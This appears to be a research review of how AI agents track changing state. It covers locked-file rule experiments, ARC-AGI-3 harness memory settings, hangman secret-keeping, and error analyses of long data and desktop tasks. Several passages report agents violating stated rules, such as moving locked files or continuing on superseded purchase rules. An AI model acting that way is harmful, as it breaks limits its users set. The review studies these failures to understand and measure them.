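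When run without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked log file 112 times. In 106 of these cases, the context explicitly gave the file as locked and no toggle had affected it since, so the agent either overlooked the lock or failed to apply the rule. Because most of the violations didn't involve a missed toggle, the 22.8% figure is weak evidence about updating. A better test needs cases in which the state has just changed.

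### Notes that go out of date

To create such cases, Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 decisions per model in which the agent had correctly noted earlier that a log file was unlocked. They ran each decision with and without an announcement that the background job had just toggled that file. The announcement made the note wrong, so moving the file would break the rule. The table shows how many times out of 75 the agent moved the file.

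| | Qwen3-8B, no toggle | Qwen3-8B, toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, no toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, notes removed | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Reasoning, notes removed | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file almost as often when its note was wrong (31 times) as when it was right (36 times). When the notes were gone, it moved the newly locked file 10 times. The outdated note therefore roughly tripled the number of unsafe moves, and the announcement did little to prevent them.

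With reasoning, both models responded much more to the toggle. Qwen3.5-9B moved the newly locked file only once when it had its notes, and in 36 of the 75 cases it checked the lock instead. Qwen3-8B still moved the file 21 times. Each time, the job had also toggled that file earlier in the episode, and the agent wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In 11 of these cases, the agent mentioned in its reasoning that the job had toggled the file "again".

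The agent may have confused the new announcement with the earlier one. To test this, the experimenters labelled each announcement with the command it followed and told the agent that each was a separate event. Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13. (The original test had given 21 and a repeat gave 26, so results vary somewhat from run to run.) The labels had no clear effect when the agent didn't reason.

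Notes can still help an agent that doesn't reason, as long as they stay correct. In 400 ordinary decisions, keeping the earlier replies and reasoning cut Qwen3.5-9B's violations from 39 to 5. Part of this drop came from caution, since the agent also made only 24 safe moves instead of 40.

### Reasoning from a different history

Mouseli and Moayedi next tested whether the model's action depends on the content of its reasoning. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning between the two histories.

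In 114 pairs of histories where the lock never changed, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning. When given the reasoning from the other history in the pair, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though the correct value was still in the context. It moved the file in 45 pairs when the file was actually unlocked, so the reasoning almost completely determined the action.

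The result was similar for Qwen3-8B when a toggle had reversed the lock. The model moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the exchanged reasoning and in 4 with its own. For Qwen3.5-9B, exchanging the reasoning after a toggle changed little. Its own reasoning reduced moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 out of 303, but the model moved the unlocked file almost as rarely (12 times). This suggests that reasoning made the model more cautious without helping it follow the toggle.

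Changing only the stated lock value had much less effect than exchanging all the reasoning. Replacing "locked" with "unlocked", or the reverse, in the model's finished reasoning changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. One edited text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still advised against touching it, and the agent left it alone. The agents apparently followed the conclusion of the reasoning rather than the facts stated in it.

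This may also explain why an accurate account of the state was no substitute for reasoning. In another 400 saved decisions per model, the experimenters inserted different texts just before the command. The table shows how many of all attempts to move or delete a file were violations.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
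| Correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

With the correct table, Qwen3-8B's violation rate fell from 49% to 32%, compared with 6% when it reasoned. But it checked fewer locks and tried to move far more files, so the number of violations rose. It often moved files that the table listed as locked. The dots didn't help either, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more text to process.

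The agent therefore needs to work out both what the state is and what it means for the next command. In the household simulation, agents completed more tasks when they received a description of the true state, but those agents wrote out their thoughts before acting. Giving the file agents both the correct table and a chance to reason would show how many of their remaining errors come from having the wrong state.

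### Why a readable state need not guide the action

Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether each file was locked. The score was how often a model gave a higher probability of being locked to a locked file than to an unlocked one, so 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last stated value was still correct. When toggles had reversed that value, it scored 0.28, so it tended to give the outdated answer. With reasoning, it scored 0.77 on the reversed values. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on them with or without reasoning.

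Probes had a similar weakness. For Qwen3-8B, they scored 0.83 to 0.97 on current values but 0.47 to 0.69 on outdated ones. Across all cases, they were about as accurate as a simple classifier based on the words in the transcript. The probes may have been detecting the last lock value in the text rather than a state that the model had updated. The 2021 beaker experiment had the same problem.

Even when a model can give the correct state, its action may not depend on that answer. Most of Qwen3-8B's violations involved locks that hadn't changed since the context last gave their value, and the model was almost always right when asked about such locks.

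The experimenters took two versions of a history, one with a file locked and one with it unlocked, and copied activations from one to the other to find out what the model's answers and commands relied on. Its answer about the lock depended mostly on activations at the words of the question, while its command depended more on activations elsewhere in the history. The model therefore seems to work out its answer when it reads the question, as CodeLlama-13B did in the boxes task, and it may not make the same calculation when it chooses an action.

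Probes can mislead in a similar way, because a probe learns whichever pattern best predicts the state, and the model may use a different one. One type of probe scored 0.98 to 0.99 at identifying whether the lock was locked. But when the experimenters copied only the part of the activations that this probe used, they reproduced at most 2% of the difference between the model's two answers. They reproduced most of that difference when they copied another pattern, which they found by averaging the differences between locked and unlocked histories.

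Changing the state inside a model and observing what it does next is better evidence that the model uses that state than reading it with a probe. Overwriting the cube's state changed the moves that Gupta and colleagues' models chose, so those models were using it. In the boxes task, the same kind of test showed that the model used the removal tag at the object's name and ignored the more readable one at the box number.

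## What the agent carries from one turn to the next

Keeping earlier reasoning in the context made only a small difference to the agents that managed locked files. In longer puzzles with unknown rules, the same model's score can rise by tens of percentage points when the harness keeps more of what the model has seen and worked out.

### Games with no stated rules

Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of turn-based puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, select a cell or undo its last action. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. Each game's first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, which later levels combine with new ones.

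The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. If the agent takes a actions on a level and the human baseline is h, then

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level. The harness ends the attempt at about five times the baseline, where the agent would score 4%. Later levels count more: in a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6, so an agent that solves only the first level scores at most 1/21, or about 5%.

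At least two people solved each game on their first try, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the games that ARC Prize uses for official results.

In the original harness, the model was told that its entire reply would be carried to the next turn, so it could leave itself notes. The harness did not carry over the private reasoning that the model produced before its reply.

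### Two settings

ARC Prize first looked to the models for the causes of the low scores. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from the leading models of May 2026. GPT-5.5 would identify the right idea and then drop it. In one game it noted that pieces moved as mirror images, but kept returning to theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Claude Opus 4.7 more often settled on a wrong theory. In another game it solved the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then carried the misunderstanding into the second level and got stuck.

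OpenAI's engineers read this analysis and looked at attempts by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports two problems they found with the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

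A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the context holds only about 42 frames. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered how a new mechanic worked after its 200th action. By that point, most of the experiments that taught an agent the rules would no longer be in its context.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, keeping its reasoning between turns and compacting old context instead of deleting it. The score nearly tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

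| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public games | 55 semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | – |

The official 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. The 38.3% comes from different games as well as a different harness, so the fivefold difference doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. The same problem affects The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which compares the 38.3% with an official score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. It's also unclear which set is harder. The March paper describes the public games as easier, which fits GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, but ARC Prize now says in its testing policy that they are harder.

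OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The scoring rule also enlarges the gain. On levels that the model solves either way, taking 41% fewer actions multiplies the score by 2.9, and reaching later levels adds more because they count for more.

More memory would probably help with only some of the failures that ARC Prize found. GPT-5.5 dropped a correct idea, which could easily happen when a model loses the reasoning behind it. But Claude Opus 4.7 carried a wrong theory about the click from one level to the next, and a harness with more memory would have preserved that theory just as well.

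### Notes or the whole reasoning

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on the semi-private games. The standard harness keeps the notes the model chooses to write. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features to compact long conversations and to keep the model's reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders can't read. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort.

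| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of puzzle levels. ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so differences of a point or two within the adapter column mean little.

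In the bottom row, Astra with the standard harness did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while any private reasoning is discarded after each turn.

The adapter still added more than 60 points in that row, where the model should have had little private reasoning to retain. If it did have little, most of the gain came from something else, and the handling of old history is the obvious candidate. This is a guess, because ARC Prize doesn't say whether the standard harness was still deleting old messages in September, and the "none" setting may not switch off every kind of hidden computation. But the result suggests that keeping the model's reasoning doesn't fully explain why the adapter works.

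In the standard harness, where little besides its notes carries over between turns, Astra developed a compact shorthand for each game. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction it faces. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two mechanisms, named after their colours, in the order Astra planned to make them. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, so that Astra didn't have to find the controls again.

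These notes mix the current state with rules and plans. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. The notes probably explain part of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, but the newer model may also be better at working out rules from whatever it can see.

### The scores of late 2026

By November, the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The same column lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which was tested with the standard harness, but doesn't label the harness for any of these scores. The increase therefore combines better models and a change of harness without distinguishing them.

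ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the announcement separated the two conditions.

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude's adapter score here is the unlabelled figure from *Results*. It is probably an adapter score, because the Gemini and GPT-6.2 figures in the same list match the adapter scores Faisal reports.

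The three models score within three points of each other with the adapters but are 31 points apart with the standard harness, where the model with the highest adapter score comes second. Much of the standard harness score now reflects how well a model copes with having to choose what to write down. That is a real skill, but a model that is poor at it can still track a puzzle almost perfectly when the harness preserves more from one turn to the next.

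### Whose score it is

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, not from the model OpenAI sells. TNW considers the fair comparison to be 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for its predecessor, and acknowledges that its earlier coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8%.

OpenAI argues that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that discards the reasoning measures a condition few users encounter. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI, since the human testers had no notepad but could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

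ARC Prize had good reasons to use a minimal harness. Before the release, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Such a harness may contain a strategy that a person worked out, in which case the score partly reflects that person's work.

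In the reply that The Decoder reports, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that the settings and costs are clearly reported. Retained reasoning and compaction qualify as general settings because they have no knowledge of the games built into them. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair. A common interface can also be unfair if it leaves out a memory feature that one company's models depend on.

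The standard score measures how well a model plays when it must decide for itself what to preserve, while the adapter score measures how well it plays with the memory its developer designed for it. ARC Prize also tried a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the actual board. Ordinary software therefore did some of the tracking, as it did in CubeBench.

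### What the games leave in view

Even a perfect score on a test like ARC-AGI-3 may be weak evidence that an agent can track hidden state. Potapov argues that such tests are effectively fully observable and don't require the agent to keep track of a changing world. An agent that sees the whole board every turn doesn't need to remember where the pieces were, because it can look again.

The objection is largely right about what the harness experiments measured. A player of ARC-AGI-3 most needs to remember how the game works, which doesn't change from move to move. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's problem was that it had to work out the game again, which is a different failure from being wrong about where a piece is.

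The frame may not show the full state of a game, though. ARC Prize's testing software identifies a position by its frame together with some "hidden state", so two positions that look the same can differ in what happens next. The paper doesn't report how many games have hidden state that matters to a player.

Potapov's AGI Maze hides much more from the agent. The agent knows the maze's size and its own starting cell, and after each step it gets a short message, for example that a wall blocked it. If it steps into a river, it is carried downstream without being told the direction. Pits teleport it to other pits. After being moved in either way, the agent may have to consider several possible positions, as the player in the cup game does after a swap it didn't see.

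In a few runs on five-by-four mazes with both rivers and pits, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time when it had only its history of moves and messages, and 60% when it also wrote notes about its progress before each move. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 40% to 70%. Lighter models solved none of these mazes even with notes.

The notes contained nothing that the history didn't already imply, and Potapov concludes that the models were not building this information internally as they read. But writing a note also gave the models another chance to think, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of having the note later. The file-lock experiment did separate the two, and fresh reasoning before each command mattered far more than keeping the old reasoning. Deleting each note after the move in AGI Maze would show whether the same is true when the agent has to track a position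 it can't see.

### A record of the state or a log of events

A harness can keep a log of everything that happened or a record of the current state. Guo and Guo's results on permission logs support using the record, since even their strongest model made more errors when it had to work out the current state from a long log than when it could read that state directly. But something has to produce the record, and a weaker model that kept its own table often got it wrong.

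Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with agents that act in *State Design Matters*. They tested open models on the three-disk Tower of Hanoi and on two kinds of grid world, where the agent fetches messages, opens doors or moves objects. One version of the prompt contained the history of the agent's steps. The other replaced that history with a summary of at most 25 tokens, such as "Agent at (5,4); bird 1 step south; fish 2 steps east", which the same model rewrote after every step.

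Summaries could improve performance over long runs, which Wong and colleagues attribute to less noise in the prompt. The benefit varied with the task and the model, and tended to appear when a short summary could capture everything relevant and the model wrote it accurately. Plain language was the most reliable format. Dictionaries and similar structures helped mainly models trained on a lot of code or structured output.

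The summary version also gave the model an extra call at every step, so this experiment has the same weakness as the one with maze notes. Wong and colleagues also found that models did better when they drew a text map of the scene before acting. They credit the act of drawing more than the information in the map, which suggests that the extra work matters.

The way a summary is updated affects whether mistakes in it persist. If the model writes each new summary from the last one and the latest step, an error can persist indefinitely. If it rereads the full history, it has a chance to correct the error, but it must process the long text that the summary was meant to replace. Wong and colleagues' formula describes the first method, but they write in their discussion of costs that the summariser also receives the full history.

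Compaction carries the same risk. In LongPuzzleBench, agents wrote mistaken summaries of levels they had lost. A log of the moves would at least have kept the evidence of what happened.

A log is also safer when the agent doesn't yet know which details matter. In the permission task the rules are fixed, so a table of current permissions contains everything needed to answer later questions. But a player in the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't know whether a colour change in the corner is decoration or a counter, and a summary written at that point may omit the change.

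Some harnesses, such as PRO-LONG, keep the full log outside the context and let the model search it. The model doesn't have to decide in advance what to keep, though it still has to work out what to search for. The Strands Agents project, which adopted this design in its toolkit for building agents, reports using between a sixth and a quarter of the billed tokens of two more specialised harnesses with similar ARC-AGI-3 scores. A paper by Alexis Fox and co-authors on giving the model a complete history to search with code won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition.

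### A secret that leaves no trace

Some reasoning can't be reconstructed from any log. In hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters. A model playing host may choose a word in its private reasoning, tell the player how many letters it has, and then lose the reasoning when the turn ends, leaving only the word's length in the conversation.

Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that an agent which sees only the public conversation can't guarantee both to keep a secret, such as the word in hangman, and to answer consistently with it. Suppose the agent is hosting a game, the board shows "ca_" and the player guesses T. The agent must fill in the last letter if the word is "cat", but say that there is no T if it is "car". The conversation so far is the same for both words, so the agent's probability of giving each reply is also the same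 for both, and it can't be certain to reply correctly in both cases.

The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret. A model that always chose the same word after the same opening could recover it each turn and play correctly, although anyone who had played before would know the answer. A model could also play without choosing a secret, by keeping its replies consistent with at least one possible word, and the player wouldn't notice anything wrong.

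Baldelli and colleagues test whether a model has committed to a word by stopping the game partway and making several copies of it. They ask the model to reveal the word in one copy, and in each of the others they ask whether the word is a particular candidate that fits the board. A consistent model says yes to the word it revealed and no to the rest, while a model with no fixed word might say yes to several or deny the one it revealed. Each question goes to a separate copy, so no answer can influence another. They use the same method for a game in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness.

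Ordinary chat models failed to stay consistent with a secret word, regardless of their size. Systems that store and retrieve facts from the conversation also failed, because the word never appeared in the conversation. Agents stayed consistent when they had a private notepad that the harness updated every turn and returned to the model. Keeping all of the model's reasoning also preserves the word, but that text grows quickly, whereas the notepad only needs to hold the word itself.

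### Why the locked files showed so little

The value of earlier reasoning seems to depend on how hard it is to replace. That difficulty differed greatly among the agents with locked files, the ARC-AGI-3 players and the hangman hosts when the harness discarded their reasoning.

| | Locked files | ARC-AGI-3, official harness in July 2026 | Hangman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 or 16 turns | Up to hundreds of actions | One word |
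| History of events | Complete | Oldest part deleted | Complete |
| Rules | Stated | Discovered by playing | Stated |
| Recovering lost reasoning | Reread a few announcements | Infer the rules again from recent moves | Impossible |

An agent that had forgotten its conclusion about beta.log could recount the toggles in a sentence or two, so retaining its reasoning saved little work. However, Qwen3-8B benefited more from retained reasoning over 16 turns than over eight.

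Length can matter even when the agent knows the rules. The MD5 test followed a fixed procedure through 196 tool calls, and gpt-oss-120b also depended on the harness keeping its reasoning there. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent must also discover the rules, so each lost conclusion is harder to replace, and the July harness deleted some of the evidence needed to replace it.

Some of the contrast comes from how researchers measured the effects. The file-lock experiment counted rule violations by models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. OpenAI used a far stronger model and a score that squares differences in efficiency. A small model may also make poorer use of its old reasoning, since Qwen3-8B often acted on outdated notes.

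No experiment has yet varied length, truncation and knowledge of the rules one at a time, but ARC-AGI-3 would allow it. Giving a model the rules of each game, while still discarding its reasoning, would show how much of the loss comes from having to rediscover the rules. Keeping the full history while discarding the reasoning would show how much comes from the deleted moves. That share could be large, judging by Astra's scores with no reasoning effort.

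## Error analyses of long computer and data tasks

State also changes during ordinary computer work. A user may redefine a customer group halfway through an analysis, or a manager may change a budget while an agent is filling in an order. Few experiments on such tasks vary one factor at a time, so most of the evidence about why agents fail comes from categorizing errors in recorded runs.

### Changing an analysis and changing it back

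*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 68 data-analysis tasks based on notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. A task has about 33 requests, which the agent answers in order by writing Python code. The variables it creates remain available for later requests.

The state includes the definitions currently in force. Suppose the user first defines high-activity users as those with at least 10 sessions. In an update, the user raises the cutoff to 20 for all later requests. In a counterfactual, the user then asks for one result with a cutoff of 5, after which the cutoff returns to 20. In a rollback, the user asks for a result under the original cutoff of 10. The agent must therefore know the current cutoff and the earlier ones.

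| Type of request | Average of five models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up something new | 44.4% | 52.4% | 46.8% |
| Update | 32.2% | 41.1% | 35.0% |
| Counterfactual | 28.5% | 36.7% | 28.9% |
| Rollback | 22.2% | 33.0% | 20.8% |

Rollbacks were the hardest type for all five models. Accuracy also fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Xu and colleagues conclude that agents are fairly good at building a state but have trouble revising and restoring it.

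The types of request differ in other ways, however. A rollback needs an earlier version to return to, so it can't come at the start of a task, and accuracy is generally lower on later requests. The types also overlap: tasks average 40 labels for 33 requests, so some rollbacks also set up or change something else.

The 47-point fall is also hard to interpret, because later requests often draw on more earlier results, and one early mistake can spoil many of them. Suppose an agent has a constant 2.3% chance of making a new mistake on each request, and any mistake ruins every later answer. Its accuracy would fall by about 47 points over 33 requests even if it got no worse at tracking. But this agent would average 69%, while the real models averaged between 32% and 48%, so compounding of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

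### Holding the request fixed

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues deleted all of GPT-5.4's variables partway through each task but left the conversation in its context. They then compared its later answers with those from an uninterrupted run. Both runs answered the same requests, so growing difficulty cannot explain any difference between them.

Deleting the variables slightly improved accuracy on tasks where the uninterrupted run had done badly or moderately well, and clearly reduced it where that run had done well. Xu and colleagues suggest that a reset removes errors from poor runs and useful work from good ones. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a task with an unusually lucky first run will tend to score lower in a second run even without a reset. Xu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 three times without resets, so comparing two of those runs in the same way would show how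 much of the pattern is due to chance.

Their method of writing the tasks would allow a better test. In the final stage, they removed some reminders of earlier filters and definitions from the requests. Testing agents on the requests with and without those reminders would keep the calculation and its place in the task the same, and change only whether the agent has to work out which definition applies. Giving the agent correct intermediate results before each request would also stop earlier mistakes from affecting the answer.

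The harness may also affect scores. On a sample of 12 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% in OpenAI's Codex and 57.0% in the standard harness. The difference could come from reasoning effort, retained reasoning or something else in Codex, and 12 tasks are too few to estimate it precisely.

### Errors inherited from earlier steps

Xu and colleagues had Codex, running GPT-5.5, classify 3,207 wrong answers from a sample of the tasks. It put between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of each model's errors in three categories specific to long tasks.

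The largest category was the cascade error, in which the current step is correct but starts from a wrong earlier result. This category doesn't show what caused the first mistake. An agent that misreads a column at the second request and then uses the resulting table correctly 20 times could produce 20 cascade errors without losing track of the state. The 52% to 69% range therefore overstates how many errors came from poor state tracking.

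State-management errors, in which the agent selects, updates or restores the wrong version, are closer to what the puzzles test. For example, the agent might use the current scores when the user asked for the earlier ones. These errors were more common than context-memory errors, in which the agent forgets a rule from earlier in the conversation. This suggests that agents had more trouble choosing between versions than remembering rules.

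The labels are fairly reliable. People who classified 200 of the errors without seeing Codex's labels agreed with them 81.5% of the time (κ = 0.75). Agreement was lower on a measure that gives every category equal weight, so the labels for rarer categories are less certain. In a second check, agreement rose to 89%, but the reviewers could see Codex's label and its evidence, which may have influenced them.

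Codex could list several causes for one answer but had to choose a main one. Its instructions allowed an inherited (cascade) error to be the main cause only if the current step added no new mistake. Inherited errors may therefore have affected more answers than the main-cause labels show.

### Old screens, missed messages and lost details

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In some tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working.

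In a travel-booking task, a pop-up advertisement keeps moving around the screen. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. The agent read the screenshot correctly, so a better memory would not help. The turn-based puzzles in earlier sections can't produce this error, because the board stays the same until the next move.

A purchase-order task tests whether agents notice new information. While the agent is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often continued with a plan based on the old rules, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed one of the approvals. This would be belief inertia if an agent had read the message and kept its old belief, but not if it had never opened the message and so had no evidence to update on.

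In the third example, the agent loses details it gathered early. To claim expenses, it has to combine receipts from emails, bank charges and personal details from an old report. Claude Opus 4.7 collected much of this evidence, but the claim it submitted had some wrong daily allowances and attachments. Yuan and colleagues attribute such errors to agents keeping important details only in their reasoning or in a compressed version of it. They don't test this by giving the agent a separate record of the details.

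They also don't count how often each of these errors occurred, but they do classify runs by whether the agent handled a particular challenge, failed because of it, or never reached it. This is useful because an agent that gets stuck before a new message arrives hasn't shown whether it would notice the message.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest when they have to recover or maintain hidden state, including in tasks that change midway. The paper's scores only partly support this. On the ten tasks that change midway, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each passed 45% to 46% of the checks on average. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, at about 44%, on tasks that required visual precision or media editing. A task can belong to several of these groups, so a low score doesn't show which challenge caused it.

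Newer models do much better on the benchmark as a whole. In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and passed an average of 54.8% of the checks in each. OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, describes this as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. It also lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7% of tasks completed and 77.9% of checks passed, on a version with modified tasks and grading. The versions are too different for an exact comparison, and total scores can't show which kinds of error have become less common.

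### How often each error occurs

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report how often different types of failure occurred. They collected 3,132 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, the command line, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. A language model then sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories, five of which are in the table.

| Category | Example | Share of failures |
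|---|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails, but the agent continues as if it had worked | 17% on the command line, 11% on websites |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent proposes changing a payments database, although an instruction still in its context forbids this | At most about 3% overall |
| History error accumulation | A click fails, and the agent keeps repeating it | 0.1% on the command line, none elsewhere |
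| Memory limitation | An early result has dropped out of the context | 15% on the command line, 6% on websites |
| Planning error | The agent tries to stack blocks before clearing a space | 37% on the command line, 75% on websites, 79% in databases, 95% with robot arms |

The environment category covers both changes that disrupt the agent's work and changes the agent fails to notice, so its frequency is only an upper limit on how often changes go undetected. On the command line, environment errors made up 44% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, while GPT-5-mini's failures were mostly planning errors (58%) and memory limitations (25%).

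The paper calls catastrophic forgetting a dominant problem, which is hard to reconcile with these frequencies. The 3% limit on forgetting comes from subtracting memory limitations from the combined total for memory limitations, forgetting and false assumptions. In another chart, that total is 27.5% instead of about 15%, so the true share of forgetting could be higher. The paper also claims that planning and memory errors become more dominant as tasks get longer, but it breaks down the errors by domain and model, not by length.

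The scheme may undercount forgetting because of the order in which it assigns labels. The paper's rule for its short examples classifies an action that has no effect as an environment error, and one that breaks an explicit instruction as a misunderstanding. Forgetting and accumulated errors come later in the list. If the language model followed the same order, it would have labelled many ignored constraints as misunderstandings and many repeated failed clicks as environment errors.

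The checks on the labels are too small to show whether the labels for forgetting or repeated actions are reliable. Two experts independently classified 40 failures with moderate to good agreement (κ = 0.61), and the language model agreed more closely with one human annotator (κ = 0.84). But if forgetting causes 3% of failures, a random sample of 40 would include only about one case of it.

Planning errors can include failures of state tracking. In one published example, a robot arm picks up a cube and then tries to grasp a second cube with the same gripper. The agent may have planned badly, or it may have lost track of whether the gripper was full. The robot-arm agents wrote their whole plan before the simulator ran any of it, so they could not notice and correct mistakes. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence about agents that receive an observation after every action.

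### Looking again before acting

Agents doing ordinary work can often recheck the true state by rereading a file's permissions, reopening a chat or taking another screenshot. In OSWorld 2.0, however, recovering from and repairing errors took up less than 7% of each model's activity. That figure doesn't show how many errors the agents could have caught, and it leaves out routine checking, which Yuan and colleagues count separately.

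Looking again helps less in data analysis. The agent can print a table at any time, but it may not be able to tell from the numbers whether the table uses the user's original definition or the latest one. To find out, it has to reread the conversation or keep a record of how it made each table.

Replaying a failed run from just before the error would be a better way to find the cause than labelling the error afterwards. In the purchase-order task, researchers could put the missed message into the agent's context and let it continue. If the agent then followed the new rule, the original failure probably came from not reading the message, but if it still followed the old rule, the problem would be in how it used the information. The experiment with locked files reran saved decisions in this way, but the error classifications for these longer tasks are based on what the agents did in the original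 runs.
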